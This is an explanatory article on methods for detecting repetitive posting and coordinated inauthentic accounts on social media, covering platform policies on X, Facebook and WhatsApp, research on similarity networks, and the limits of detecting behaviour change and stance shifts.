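If repeating a post works, posts with many early repeats should reach more people. Toya and colleagues tested this by pairing posts that had early repeats with posts that had none but had grown in the same way up to that point, then comparing how many different people had reacted after seven days. They also estimated the reach of each post's most active repeater from the number of people who usually reacted after that account reposted something once.

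When the repeats came in the first three hours and the main repeater had low reach, about 41% as many people reacted to the post as to its match. When the main repeater had high reach, there was no reliable difference. Across all the pairs for this window, doubling the repeater's reach was associated with about 13% more people reacting relative to the matched post, while doubling the number of repeats was associated with about 12% fewer. The researchers also compared repeated posts with matched posts that an account of similar reach had reposted only once. In that comparison, the difference almost disappeared for most time windows.

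The study is observational, so it doesn't show that repeating a post holds it back. The same results could appear if small accounts choose to repeat posts that are already failing, or if several large accounts join in repeating posts that are already succeeding. The comparisons used between 0.5% and 7.2% of eligible repeated posts, depending on the time window, because most had no close match. The researchers settled their questions and methods while looking at the data, so they present the findings as hypotheses for others to test.

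They also had no record of who saw each post. Repeats may have reached few new readers while still showing the same followers the same claim five times, and the illusory truth experiments test this kind of repeated exposure. The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that repeating a post spreads it further, but it doesn't show whether the repeats made anyone believe the claim.

The evidence that repeats inflate counts is stronger, because the inflation is partly a matter of arithmetic. Compared with the matched posts, total reactions grew roughly 6% to 23% more than the number of people reacting.

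### A giveaway, an enthusiast and a spam network

The post with the most repeaters in the data was a prize draw run by a convenience-store chain. It invited people to follow the chain, repost the message and enter again every day, and 18,874 accounts reposted it at least three times within a week. A platform that ranked posts by their number of repeaters would have treated this one as the most suspicious. Seriality distinguishes a popular prize draw like this from an organised group. The post's seriality was 0.00 because hardly any of the entrants made a habit of repeating posts.

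Repetition is much less helpful for judging political posts. Of the 151,409 repeated posts that matched the political word lists, 80.9% had only one repeater. That person typically reposted a message for or against a party, or a call to vote, between three and nine times. Toya and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether this is organised manipulation or an enthusiastic individual. Methods that look for coordination won't find these accounts, because no other account is repeating the same post.

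An account's history isn't enough to show whether it belongs to an organised group. A devoted party volunteer could easily repeat 100 posts in a year, which is about two a week. Three such volunteers who repeated the same post could meet the study's definition of an organised group without ever being in contact. Many of the political posts in that category have about four repeaters, no more than six repeats and no synchrony, so they may be the work of a small covert team or of four people with the same opinions.

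The clearest results come from spam. In one example, 2,661 habitual accounts repeated a Chinese-language money-making post in daily bursts. In another, 875 accounts repeated an advertisement for adult videos every day, but not at the same time. Seriality identifies both groups, while the 60-second test identifies only the first. A limit on each account's repeats might catch neither, because a large group can divide the posts among so many accounts that none exceeds the limit.

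Repetition distinguishes spam networks from shoppers fairly well, but it is the weakest signal on political persuasion, where the case for replacing fact-checking depends on it most. The researchers propose remedies for lone repeaters that partly avoid this problem. A platform could give repeats of the same post less prominence while leaving the first share alone, or show the number of people who reacted separately from the number of reactions. Neither step requires deciding whether someone is a manipulator, and an enthusiast affected by mistake would lose only the extra exposure.

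### What X and Facebook prohibit

X's rules against repetition are broad. In May 2022, the company, then called Twitter, banned posting existing content "in a duplicative manner", whether alone or with other accounts. Saliou (2022), in *Twitter bans duplicated tweets*, thought the rule should help against practices like those of Éric Zemmour's team, which had simulated grassroots support in that year's French presidential election. X's current policy, *Authenticity* (2025), prohibits repeatedly posting near-identical messages, known as "copypasta", and "posting and deleting the same content repeatedly". It doesn't specifically mention undoing and redoing a repost.

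The same policy lets one person run up to ten accounts if the accounts don't post the same material or promote each other. It also prohibits "compensating others" to inflate an account's numbers. Read literally, this rule could cover a prize draw that rewards people for reposting, although nothing in the policy suggests that X intends this. The policy allows people to coordinate "authentically" to support or oppose a cause, so similar posts from many accounts aren't a violation in themselves, and somebody still has to decide whether the accounts are genuine.

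Penalties range from a puzzle or a request for a phone number to reduced visibility and permanent suspension, and users can appeal. According to an older X page on copypasta, duplicate posts did not on their own lead to removal or suspension, but the current policy contains no such assurance. Roya News' *"X" to cut payouts for accounts relying on misleading content* reports that X also cut payments by 60% to accounts that collect and repost news. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, complained of accounts "flooding the timeline with hundreds of repetitive or stolen posts daily".

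On Facebook, Meta prohibits creating accounts, posting or sharing "at very high frequencies", whether by hand or automatically. It may also restrict accounts that act less often if they show other signs of spam, such as repetitive content. Considering both frequency and other signs makes sense because a busy shop and a spammer may post at the same rate, but users can't tell where the limit is.

In *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (2025), Meta announced that networks using hundreds of accounts to share the same spam would no longer earn money and might reach fewer people. Meta described this as acting on behaviour, regardless of viewpoint. But one tactic it penalises is adding a caption unrelated to the picture, such as aeroplane facts under a photograph of a dog. Posting logs can't show this mismatch, so enforcing the rule requires examining a post's content, though not checking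 whether it is true.

Three months later, Meta's *Combating Unoriginal Content to Protect and Elevate Creators* (2025) extended the penalties to accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photographs or text without permission or meaningful changes. Such an account temporarily loses the right to earn money, and Facebook shows everything it posts to fewer people. Facebook also demotes duplicate videos. In the first half of 2025 Meta had already acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement, but we can learn little about political manipulation from this total. The new rules mainly protect creators from copying. A propagandist who makes original videos wouldn't break them, nor would someone who posts the same material on several of their own Pages.

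### Banning accounts whose messages nobody can read

WhatsApp has to rely more heavily on behaviour because its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and the recipients can read them. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains how the company detects bulk messaging under this constraint. At the time, it was banning more than two million accounts a month out of 1.5 billion users, and over 75% of the banned accounts had no recent complaint against them.

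The easiest cases involve speeds no person could reach. If an account registers and five minutes later tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, WhatsApp's software bans it immediately. The software also checks for signs of human activity. WhatsApp normally shows the recipient a notice when someone is typing, so an account that keeps sending messages without ever triggering this notice is probably automated.

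Slower activity is harder to interpret. A new account that messages dozens of people who don't have its number may be starting a spam attack, or its owner may be telling friends about a new phone number. WhatsApp then considers other evidence, such as whether the account was registered from a network that known abusers had recently used or with a phone number similar to one involved in abuse. About 20% of bans happened at registration, before the account had sent anything. Those bans depend on resemblance to past abusers, not on repetition by the account, so they could also affect an honest person who shares a network with a spammer.

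WhatsApp trains this software on accounts it has banned. If some of those bans were mistakes, the software may repeat them. In 2019 the company said it still aimed to feed information about such mistakes back into the system quickly.

WhatsApp can examine messages that users report, as well as accounts' behaviour. It weighs reports instead of just counting them, because a group could organise false ones to get somebody banned. A report about a stranger's first message counts for more than one about somebody the complainant had contacted first.

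*Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, judged that user reports and metadata analysis were the detection methods most likely to preserve the privacy of encrypted services. It also pointed out the limits of metadata. A message that people forward many times may simply be interesting, and records of who contacted whom are sensitive even when the content of the messages stays secret. A service that monitors behaviour closely enough to catch careful manipulators will therefore also collect a good deal of information about its other users.

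It is hard to tell how often WhatsApp bans the wrong people. According to Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies* (2026), it banned 5,470,958 Indian accounts in April 2026 and received 9,421 appeals against bans through its complaints process. NDTV's *WhatsApp Suspends Over 9.8 Million Accounts In India In June* reports that 16,069 appeals in an earlier month led to action on 756 accounts, or just under 5%. This isn't an error rate, because people who lose an account by mistake may just open another, and a rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right.

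On 3 August 2026, WhatsApp put some accounts in India and elsewhere "under review" for 24 hours and blocked their owners from using any part of the app. The owners had received no warning, according to The Hitavada's *Several WhatsApp users say accounts 'put under review'* (2026). A spokesperson said of the company's bans, "Sometimes we get this wrong". Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026) noted that the company didn't specify what had triggered the reviews.

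## Coordination among accounts

When an operator divides the work among hundreds of accounts, each one may look ordinary, and investigators can find the group only by comparing accounts with each other. Most academic methods for doing this follow the framework in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020).

### From reposts to clusters

The procedure has six main steps:

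1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of action that accounts might have in common. Reposts, links, images and posting times are typical choices. Investigators usually leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
2. Link each account to the items it shared, such as the posts it reposted.
3. Give popular items less weight, because thousands of unconnected people may share the same celebrity's post.
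4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the pairs above a threshold.
6. Extract the clusters of accounts that the remaining links join together.

Suppose account A reposts items 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B reposts 1, 2, 3 and 5, and account C reposts 1, 6, 7 and 8. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If every item counts equally and each account reposts an item only once, the formula is:

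similarity = items both reposted ÷ √(items the first reposted × items the second reposted)

A and B share three items, so their similarity is 3 ÷ √(4 × 4), or 0.75. A and C share only item 1, which gives 0.25.

Now suppose item 1 was a viral video that every account in the data reposted. The standard weighting, called TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times an account shared an item by the logarithm of the ratio of all accounts to accounts that shared the item. For the video, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the video no longer affects the similarity scores. A and B each have three items left and share two of them, so if the remaining items all have equal weight, their similarity becomes 0.67. The similarity between A and C falls to 0 because they have no other items in common.

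A threshold of 0.5 would keep the link between A and B. A fourth account, D, reposts items 3, 5 and 9. Its similarity is 0.67 to B but only 0.33 to A, so D is linked to B but not to A. A, B and D still form one cluster if the investigator groups all accounts connected by a chain of links, as Pacheco and colleagues did. Two members of the same cluster may therefore have little in common. Other researchers use algorithms that find densely linked groups, which reduces this problem but adds another choice that affects the result.

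Pacheco and colleagues applied the procedure to Twitter accounts that had discussed the White Helmets, volunteer rescuers in the Syrian civil war whom Russian-backed disinformation campaigns had targeted. They left out accounts with fewer than ten reposts and kept the most similar 0.5% of account pairs. One resulting cluster reposted messages against the White Helmets, and another reposted messages supporting them. The calculation used only the posts' identification numbers, so it was strictly content-agnostic. It couldn't show whether anyone had organised either cluster or whether the members were honest about who they were.

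### What to compare

Passing a user name from one account to another is a strong sign of coordination. Twitter let one account give up its name and another take it over, but two strangers seldom do this by accident. Pacheco and colleagues found six accounts that had passed seven names between them, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts posed as political fundraising campaigns to try to take money from both sides.

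Other traces require some processing of content, but not a judgement about whether it is true. For the 2019 Hong Kong protests, the researchers compared the colours in the images that accounts had posted, which let them match cropped or brightened copies. They found 315 accounts in three clusters, some for the protests and some against. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, they looked for accounts that had used the same sequence of hashtags on the same day, since an operator who rewrites each message may still keep the hashtags. On the day shown in the paper, the largest cluster had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that sent Donald Trump a message whenever somebody died from gun violence.

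The researchers also estimated how likely the accounts in three of their case studies were to be bots. In two, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so a detector that checked accounts individually for signs of automation would have missed them.

Investigators often add a time limit, so that two accounts match only if they act close together. In the studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed, the limit ranges from one second to a week or more. Short limits suit tightly scripted operations, while longer ones are needed to catch groups that form spontaneously. If investigators divide time into separate one-hour windows, reposts at 11:59 and 12:01 don't match, even though they are two minutes apart. Overlapping windows solve this but require more computing.

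Reposting within a very short time limit doesn't prove coordination either. In *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020) looked for accounts that had reposted the same source within ten seconds at least twice. Many of the sources were popular news outlets such as Reuters. The researchers thought the accounts reposting them were probably independent bots, unconnected to the outlets, that were using the news to gain followers.

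The researchers learned more by comparing original posts. They linked accounts that had published similar text within ten seconds of each other, and found what they called a factory of news websites. Its accounts posted the same headline with links to apparently different outlets, though any one of these posts would have looked like ordinary promotion. The outlets' sites were identical except for the address and the name in the banner.

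Accounts can post identical text innocently, because the share button on news sites fills in the headline for the reader. Pacheco and colleagues checked this for one *New York Times* headline. The button's text appeared in eight tweets over more than 16 hours, no two in the same minute. Accounts using an automation service had posted their own version of the headline a day earlier, in three times as many tweets, all within a minute. In this case the time limit separated readers from automated accounts, though a more popular article could easily produce several genuine shares within ten seconds.

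### How similar is too similar?

The threshold for linking accounts largely determines how many an investigator finds. When Pacheco and colleagues required two pairs of similar tweets instead of one to link accounts in the White Helmets data, the network shrank by 60%. The stricter threshold may have removed false matches, but it could also have removed groups whose operators used different accounts on different days.

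Another drawback of keeping a fixed percentage of pairs is that the top 0.5% will contain some even if nobody in the data has coordinated anything. According to the survey by Mannocci and colleagues, researchers typically choose thresholds arbitrarily, and a threshold that works for one data set can't simply be reused on another.

One response is to measure coordination by degree. Some researchers raise the similarity threshold step by step and score each cluster of accounts by the point at which it breaks up. A group that holds together at 0.9 is more tightly coordinated than one that dissolves at 0.3. A platform could use this score to decide how much evidence it needs before acting, for instance by sending loosely coordinated groups to an investigator and limiting the reach of only the tightest ones. However, the score still measures similarity, so a fan club may well score higher than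 a careful covert operation.

To decide whether a similarity score is surprising, an investigator needs to know what scores independent users would produce. One way to estimate this is to reassign the reposts at random a thousand times, keeping each account as active and each post as popular as before, and recalculate the similarities each time. If a pair's real similarity exceeds nearly all the random ones, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues suggested tests of this kind in 2020 but did not carry them out. Such tests can also flag independent users, because real people don't choose posts at random. Two supporters of the same party will share many of the same posts even if they have never heard of each other.

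A stricter baseline uses real people with the same interests. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) retested an earlier claim that thirteen states had deliberately worked together on Twitter. The study used accounts that Twitter had attributed to state operations and control accounts that had discussed the same topics over the same period. If two states were cooperating, their operators' accounts should have resembled each other more than the corresponding control accounts did.

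Coordination between the states' operators never exceeded the control level by a statistically significant margin in 197 tests covering reposts, replies, links, hashtags, wording and very fast reposts. The operators from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed close to those from Qatar when the researchers simply added up their interactions. When compared with the control accounts, however, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about half the time. This doesn't prove that the states never cooperated, and the controls came from a hashtag search that may have picked conversations that were too broad or too narrow. But it shows that accounts discussing the same topic can easily appear to be coordinating. The field still has no agreed baseline, according to the survey by Mannocci and colleagues.

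### Combining several traces

An operator might use some accounts to repost and others to reply, so a method based on only one kind of activity would miss part of the group. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of combining several kinds. It uses two Twitter datasets, one from the month before the British general election of 2019 and one covering a Russian operation from 2009 to 2018. The second contains 3,293 accounts that Twitter had identified as part of the operation and 31,303 control accounts. In both datasets, the researchers compared accounts by their reposts, replies, mentions, hashtags and links.

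| Rule for linking two accounts | Accounts left, British election | Accounts left, Russian operation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar on any one trace | 39,646 | 6,921 |
| Similar on all five traces | 257 | 6 |

Both extremes worked badly on the Russian data. Requiring all five traces left only six accounts, out of more than three thousand in the operation. Accepting any one trace left 6,921, of which at least 3,628 must have been control accounts, since the operation had too few accounts to make up more of the total. For the British election, nobody knows which accounts were really coordinated. The figure of 39,646 is certainly not an estimate of how many people coordinated, because the researchers kept only the most active 5% of users for each type of action and set some thresholds partly to limit the amount of computing.

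Different traces also revealed different groups. In the British data, none of the large clusters based on replies matched one based on reposts, while those based on mentions matched the repost clusters completely. Mannocci and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the five networks separate but allowing a cluster to extend across several of them. On the Russian data, this method found 40 clusters of operation accounts, substantially more than merging the networks did, but the advantage largely disappeared with a different clustering algorithm.

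Nearly all of the large clusters in the Russian data consisted almost entirely of either operation accounts or control accounts. The method therefore separated the two groups well, but it took Twitter's labels to show which clusters were which. The three largest clusters from the recommended approach had 1,020, 922 and 905 members, and every account in the second was a control. Without the labels, an investigator would have seen three large coordinated groups and could not have told from their size which one to leave alone.

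### Accounts with the same working habits

Similarity networks can't find accounts that avoid sharing the same items. But people who do the same job may still develop the same habits, and Schneider and colleagues used this to identify Russian trolls on Reddit without reading their posts. They described each account by a "behavioural policy", which gives the probability that the account will start a thread, comment on one, reply to somebody or wait, depending on how other users have recently responded.

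The 99 trolls fell into three groups. Fifty mostly started threads, which made up about 85% of the typical account's actions, and 31 mostly commented directly on other people's threads. People who want a conversation reply to comments, but hardly any account in either group did. The remaining 18 behaved more like ordinary users, although they still started far more threads. Trolls were about twice as likely as other users to post again within a minute, and more than three times as likely to go over 72 hours without posting.

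When the researchers replaced a random tenth of each account's actions, the score of their simplest method fell only from 94.4% to 93.4%, and it stayed above 80% with half the actions replaced. These replacements were random, but an operator could deliberately change the habit that best separates trolls from other users by telling staff to reply more often.

The method judges each account individually, so it can flag a troll even when the other accounts in its campaign are on another platform. It has to learn from known trolls, whereas a similarity network needs no examples. A similarity network can therefore reveal an unknown campaign, and behavioural policies can then help find more accounts from the same operator.

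### Coordinated spam on Japanese X

Research on coordination has concentrated on elections and wars, but *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, by Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), suggests that most coordination in one large population is not political. The researchers had an archive of posts that X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. Many came from accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese, which they recognised by the near-absence of kana, the phonetic characters that Japanese uses and Chinese doesn't.

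The researchers looked for repeated text, ignoring emojis, links, spaces and other superficial differences. A text counted as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. These criteria identified 734,173 accounts with about 495 million posts. The cut-off of one half mattered little, because coordinated texts made up either nearly all or almost none of most accounts' posts.

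Political claims made up 0.038% of these accounts' posts. Nearly 30% of the posts had no recognisable message, about 24% were about everyday topics such as food and the weather, and about 23% offered ways to make money. A language model sorted the posts. It often disagreed with human coders, especially about illegal material, but using the humans' labels would have lowered the political share only to 0.035%.

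The coordinated posting also seemed to be motivated more by money than by events. On 8 November 2024, X began paying creators according to the reactions they received from paying subscribers. Three days later a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, and on 13 November coordinated posting surged. Posts meant to bury news of the attack should have contained words that people would search for, but only three of about 207,500 coordinated posts with text did. Words about the payment scheme were seven times as common as among other Chinese-language accounts. Ichikawa and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because a change in how X classified posts could also have caused the surge.

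By the time the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.79% of the coordinated accounts, compared with 22% of a sample of the other Chinese-language accounts. X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so the difference supports the method only indirectly. The typical coordinated account had been active for less than two days, and this crude kind of spam is probably the easiest to recognise.

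The 0.038% figure is weaker evidence about political manipulation than it might seem, because the study excluded operations that posted mainly in Japanese, which are the ones most likely to influence Japanese voters, and couldn't detect campaigns that varied their wording. Even 0.038% of 495 million is about 188,000 posts. A platform that uses a detector for coordinated text will mostly find spam, so somebody will have to look through the results for political operations.

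### Eleven groups in the Israel–Hamas war

Political campaigns are much easier to find in data about a war. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from the ten weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, by 1.5 million accounts. They compared whom each account reposted and the hashtags, links, words and images it used, then kept only the most similar 0.001% of pairs and the clusters with at least six members.

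This left 11 groups with 541 accounts in total. No two accounts were similar enough in their hashtags, links or images to be grouped on that basis. Three groups had pasted identical text, and the others had reposted the same few accounts. The largest group promoted accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader. Others spread messages from a Muslim community in Britain, appealed for satellite internet in Gaza or repeated the warnings of American right-wing commentators.

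Coordination is weak evidence of whether accounts are authentic. The members of one group had all posted the same call for a ceasefire, written by a Quaker lobbying organisation that ran the campaign openly under its own name. Apart from that text, the accounts had published almost nothing of their own, only large numbers of reposts. Elmas and colleagues suspect that a network of bots may have joined an honest campaign, but say they would need more evidence to confirm it.

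The researchers then looked for groups that were spreading misleading claims. They had an AI model assess the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had reposted, and checked the ones it flagged. Twelve were misleading, and they came from just three groups. The count is probably a little low, because the researchers checked only the flagged posts and the method left out a fourth group that had pasted one of the same disputed claims into its own tweets. Still, most of the groups were posting advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals.

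Five of the twelve posts came from a fact-checking organisation in India. They claimed that Al Jazeera had staged footage of dead bodies in Gaza, but the video showed a student protest in Egypt in 2013. The group that reposted these claims used less hostile language than ordinary users, so a filter for toxic posts would have missed it.

Finally, Elmas and colleagues simulated removing accounts. The twelve misleading posts had been reposted a total of 237 times by 178 coordinated accounts. If a platform knew which posts were misleading and removed the 30 accounts that had reposted them most, it would eliminate 37% of those reposts, and five of the twelve posts would lose all their coordinated support. If it didn't know, and removed the 30 accounts that had reposted the most popular posts of any kind, it would eliminate far fewer of those reposts, and none of the twelve posts would lose all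 its coordinated support. Many of the accounts removed would have been busy advocates.

A defender of behavioural moderation could fairly object that this measures the wrong thing, since the approach targets fake accounts whether or not their claims are true. But the similarity network doesn't identify fake accounts either. It finds groups, and to decide what is wrong with any of them, a platform needs something more, such as evidence about who runs the accounts or a judgement about what they say.

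### Coordination as a guide for fact-checkers

Fact-checkers can judge claims but don't have time to look at most of them, so a list of links that suspicious groups are promoting could help them choose what to check. Vera.ai, a research project funded mainly by the European Union, built a system to provide this list, which Giglietto, Marino and colleagues (2025) describe in *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods*.

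The project's detection software, CooRTweet, looks for accounts that share the same links, images, text or audio. An alert system built around this kind of detection monitors coordinated accounts continuously and posts its findings on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It began as a small pilot and went on to track more than 10,000 coordinated links and over 2,100 accounts it had not previously identified. In early tests on data with known answers, CooRTweet detected 92% of the coordination, but this figure does not measure how often it raises false alarms. The alert system's totals include coordinated links whether or not they were misleading.

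False alarms matter less here than they would in automatic enforcement. If an alert leads to a harmless article that a fan club is sharing, the fact-checker wastes a few minutes, but no account is suspended. The system can therefore use a lower threshold for alerts than a platform should use for suspensions.

The project also uses the software to trace who is behind a story. Its tutorial examines a network of accounts that shared posts about the Pope's illness. The coordination analysis leads to one Facebook profile. A separate tool identified the profile's photograph as AI-generated, which gives a reason to doubt that the profile belongs to a real person.

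The vera.ai team assesses campaigns by asking whether the accounts are coordinated, whether they are authentic, where the material comes from and what impact it has. A similarity network helps mainly with the first question. Fact-checkers can help with the others by examining the sources and the claims, and their verdicts provide what Elmas and colleagues found missing when they removed accounts based on activity alone. Once a fact-checker has found a link to be false, the record of which accounts shared it together shows which ones to watch for the next false link.

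## Shared changes of stance and behaviour

A similarity network shows which accounts resembled each other over some period. Investigators can also follow accounts over time and look for shared changes, because an operator with a new client may redirect hundreds of accounts at once. For example, 400 accounts that opposed a planned nuclear plant on Monday might all support it by Friday. An account's stance and behaviour can also change independently of each other.

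A shared change of stance sounds the most suspicious, but researchers have tested it least. Their best results concern changes in how accounts act.

### Measuring how much an account's habits change

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, published in March 2026, tests whether bots and covert campaigns change their habits by unusual amounts. The software turns an account's history into a string of symbols. T stands for an original post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause, so an account that replied, waited, posted, waited and reposted becomes p.T.r. A second string records whether each post contained text, a link, a hashtag, a picture or a mention of somebody, but not what the text meant.

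The software then cuts the strings into segments. The researchers tried cutting them at every pause of more than an hour, at the end of each week, or after every four actions. They compared each segment either with the one before it or with all the earlier segments joined together.

The measure that worked best on influence campaigns, the normalised compression distance, relies on file compression. A compression program saves space by storing a repeated pattern only once. If two segments contain the same patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. Writing C for the compressed length, the formula is:

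distance = (C of both segments joined − the smaller C) ÷ the larger C

Suppose two segments compress to 40 and 50 bytes. The joined string might compress to 55 bytes if they share most of their patterns, giving a distance of (55 − 40) ÷ 50, or 0.3. It might compress to only 88 bytes if they share almost none, giving a distance of 0.96.

Each account now has a set of distances for its actions and another for its content. The software divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten ranges and records how each set is distributed across them, which gives a profile of 20 numbers. A nearest-neighbour classifier then finds the labelled accounts whose profiles are most similar to a new account's and gives the new account the label that most of them have.

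Human accounts typically changed a little from segment to segment, with distances between 0.1 and 0.3. Some bots hardly changed and others changed drastically. Members of the same influence campaign changed in similar ways, but the pattern differed between campaigns.

The study scores its classifiers with three measures:

precision = manipulators flagged ÷ all accounts flagged

recall = manipulators flagged ÷ all manipulators

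F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On one network of bots, an older method that looked for shared hashtags had a precision of 1.00, meaning practically everything it flagged was a bot. But it found only 21% of the bots, a recall of 0.21, so its F1 was 0.34.

| F1 scores | Behaviour change | Shared reposts | Shared hashtags | Similar timing | Botometer |
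|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 influence campaigns, average | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.76 | – |
| Network of bots using ChatGPT | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.99 | – |
| Bots of many kinds | 0.86 | – | – | – | 0.92 |

The new method beat all three older ones in 24 of the 32 campaigns. It did worse than two of them on the ChatGPT network, whose 1,140 bots shared similar material on a different schedule from human users. Botometer, a well-known bot detector, also did better, but it uses more than 1,000 features, while the new method uses 20.

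The average of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks that a platform could find an unknown campaign. When the researchers tested an account, the classifier had already learned from all the other accounts in the same campaign. Methods based on shared reposts don't need such examples. The researchers also reported the best of many settings, and they used equal numbers of campaign and control accounts, whereas real manipulators are rare enough for false alarms to outnumber them. They left changes of topic to future work, so the study provides no evidence about changes of stance.

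Accounts in one operation can also change their habits together. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) followed state-linked Twitter accounts over several years. Up to 2017, the average account's six busiest hours of the day contained 55% of its activity, but by 2019 they contained 99%. New accounts explain only part of this change, because activity also became more concentrated in 69% of the 209 accounts active in both years. Managers may have imposed working hours or introduced scheduling software, but Tian and Rizoiu couldn't tell which. They also knew from the start that the accounts belonged together. Office workers might show a similar shift if their employer changed their hours.

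### How software infers a stance

Stance detection means working out from a text whether its author supports a proposition, opposes it or is neutral. In *Pro or Anti?*, Ng and Carley (2021) did this for COVID-19 vaccines, mainly through hashtags. They labelled a list of hashtags by hand as pro-vaccine or anti-vaccine, and revised the list as the meanings changed. An algorithm then passed the labels from hashtags to the accounts that used them, and from those accounts to their other hashtags.

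In *Winds of Change* (2021), Poddar, Mondal and colleagues instead trained a language model on hand-labelled tweets. They counted an account as pro-vaccine or anti-vaccine in a given period only if it had posted at least three tweets about vaccines and more than 70% of them took that side. Two people checked 300 of the accounts and agreed with the classification of 291.

Stance detection software interprets what a post says without judging whether it is true. This often requires background information about the subject. In *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts*, Burghardt, Rao and colleagues (2023) gave their model information from Wikipedia to help it classify the stance of tweets about the 2017 French presidential candidates.

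People find the task difficult too. Poddar and colleagues asked three annotators to label 1,700 tweets, and all three agreed on only 785. In the French study, agreement about the attitudes in a tweet was 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers also become less accurate over time. When Poddar and colleagues trained a model on one set of vaccine tweets and tested it on a set from another period, its F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.72.

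Some of these errors could look like a shared change of stance. In early 2021 many supporters of vaccination complained that their governments were mismanaging it, and the software misclassified some of them as opponents. The researchers checked 50 supposed anti-vaxxers from that period and found that six were pro-vaccine. A platform tracking stances might therefore have concluded that a group of supporters had turned against vaccines in the same few weeks, when they had only become impatient to get one.

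### When a shared shift points to control

A shared shift is evidence of control only to the extent that it would be less likely without control. Imagine 100 accounts, each with a 1% chance of changing its stance in any week. If the accounts are independent, about one should change each week, and 20 changes in the same week would be almost impossible. But if a news story raises every account's chance to 20%, about 20 should change even if nobody controls them. The calculation that made the shift look suspicious assumed that the accounts had nothing in common, which is never true of accounts that discuss the same issue.

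News is the most obvious reason for many people to change stance at once. *To be a pro-vax or not, the COVID-19 vaccine conundrum on Twitter* (2023) describes stance changes on 9 November 2020, the day Pfizer announced the first results of its vaccine trial. Popular accounts also prompt many changes at once. The study counted 8.2 million tweets that took the opposite side from the same user's previous tweet, and over half of them were retweets of, or replies to, 6,200 users. This count is very loose, because people may retweet something they disagree with. Using a stricter rule, Poddar and colleagues found only 675 accounts that had changed sides, about 2.5% of those they could compare from one period to the next.

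Even those 675 accounts mostly changed in the same direction within each period. Between 2018–19 and 2020, 218 accounts turned against vaccines and 21 turned in favour. Between 2020 and early 2021, when vaccination had begun, 329 turned in favour and 121 against. A detector designed to flag accounts that change stance in the same direction at the same time would have flagged accounts in both periods, although the pandemic is enough to explain the changes.

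Tian and Rizoiu used the posting times of 938 public Telegram channels to test a way of separating a group's own coordination from its reaction to the news. Channels associated with Iranian news agencies posted in the same ten-minute windows far more than their weekly routines would explain, as did a group of channels advertising cryptocurrency. The researchers then compared how synchronised each group's members were with each other and with similar channels outside the group. The Iranian-agency channels were only about 1.08 times as synchronised with each other as with outsiders, which suggests that they were all following the same events. The ratio was 1.20 for the cryptocurrency group and 1.81 for a group of channels that promoted one another. A ratio above 1 doesn't show who runs a group or whether it is honest. Investigators could make the same comparison for stances by checking whether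 similar accounts outside the group also changed sides.

A test for accounts that change their stance together would also flag a political party that openly changes its policy. Suppose a party drops its opposition to a nuclear plant on Monday. By Wednesday its councillors and volunteers are defending the plant, many of them in wording from head office, while the plant's other opponents still oppose it. The party directed this shift openly, but moderators can't tell that from the members' stances alone. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes telling authentic from inauthentic coordination as "still largely unsolved".

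Elections can force people to change their stance or behaviour on set dates. Eleven candidates stood in the first round of the 2017 French presidential election and only two went through, so people who had campaigned for the other nine had to choose a new side or drop out. Burghardt and colleagues found that the tactics of coordinated accounts also varied with the voting rounds. Operators therefore often have most reason to redirect fake accounts just when genuine supporters have most reason to change sides or drop out.

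Genuine persuasion can also spread through a group. *StanceFlip* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when people in a conversation will change sides, lists logical correction, emotional resonance and social pressure among the triggers. One user in Poddar and colleagues' data had doubted vaccine safety, then wrote in 2020 that their husband had died after catching the coronavirus and that they planned to get vaccinated.

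Ng and Carley found that opponents made up 41% of the contacts of accounts that changed stance, compared with 20% for accounts that didn't. The contacts may have persuaded them, but people may also seek out opponents once they begin to have doubts. If friends do persuade each other, a cluster of connected accounts will change sides within a short time, much as it would if one operator ran them all.

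When an account has been sold, a sudden change in its behaviour can reveal that someone new controls it. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) defines misleading repurposing as changing an account so that it represents a new identity or purpose while misleading the public about its history. The paper describes a Turkish account that posed as an attractive woman and posted romantic quotations until it had 40,000 followers. Its owner then sold it on an underground forum. The buyer deleted the old tweets, renamed the account and used it to attack a civic organisation during the 2015 elections.

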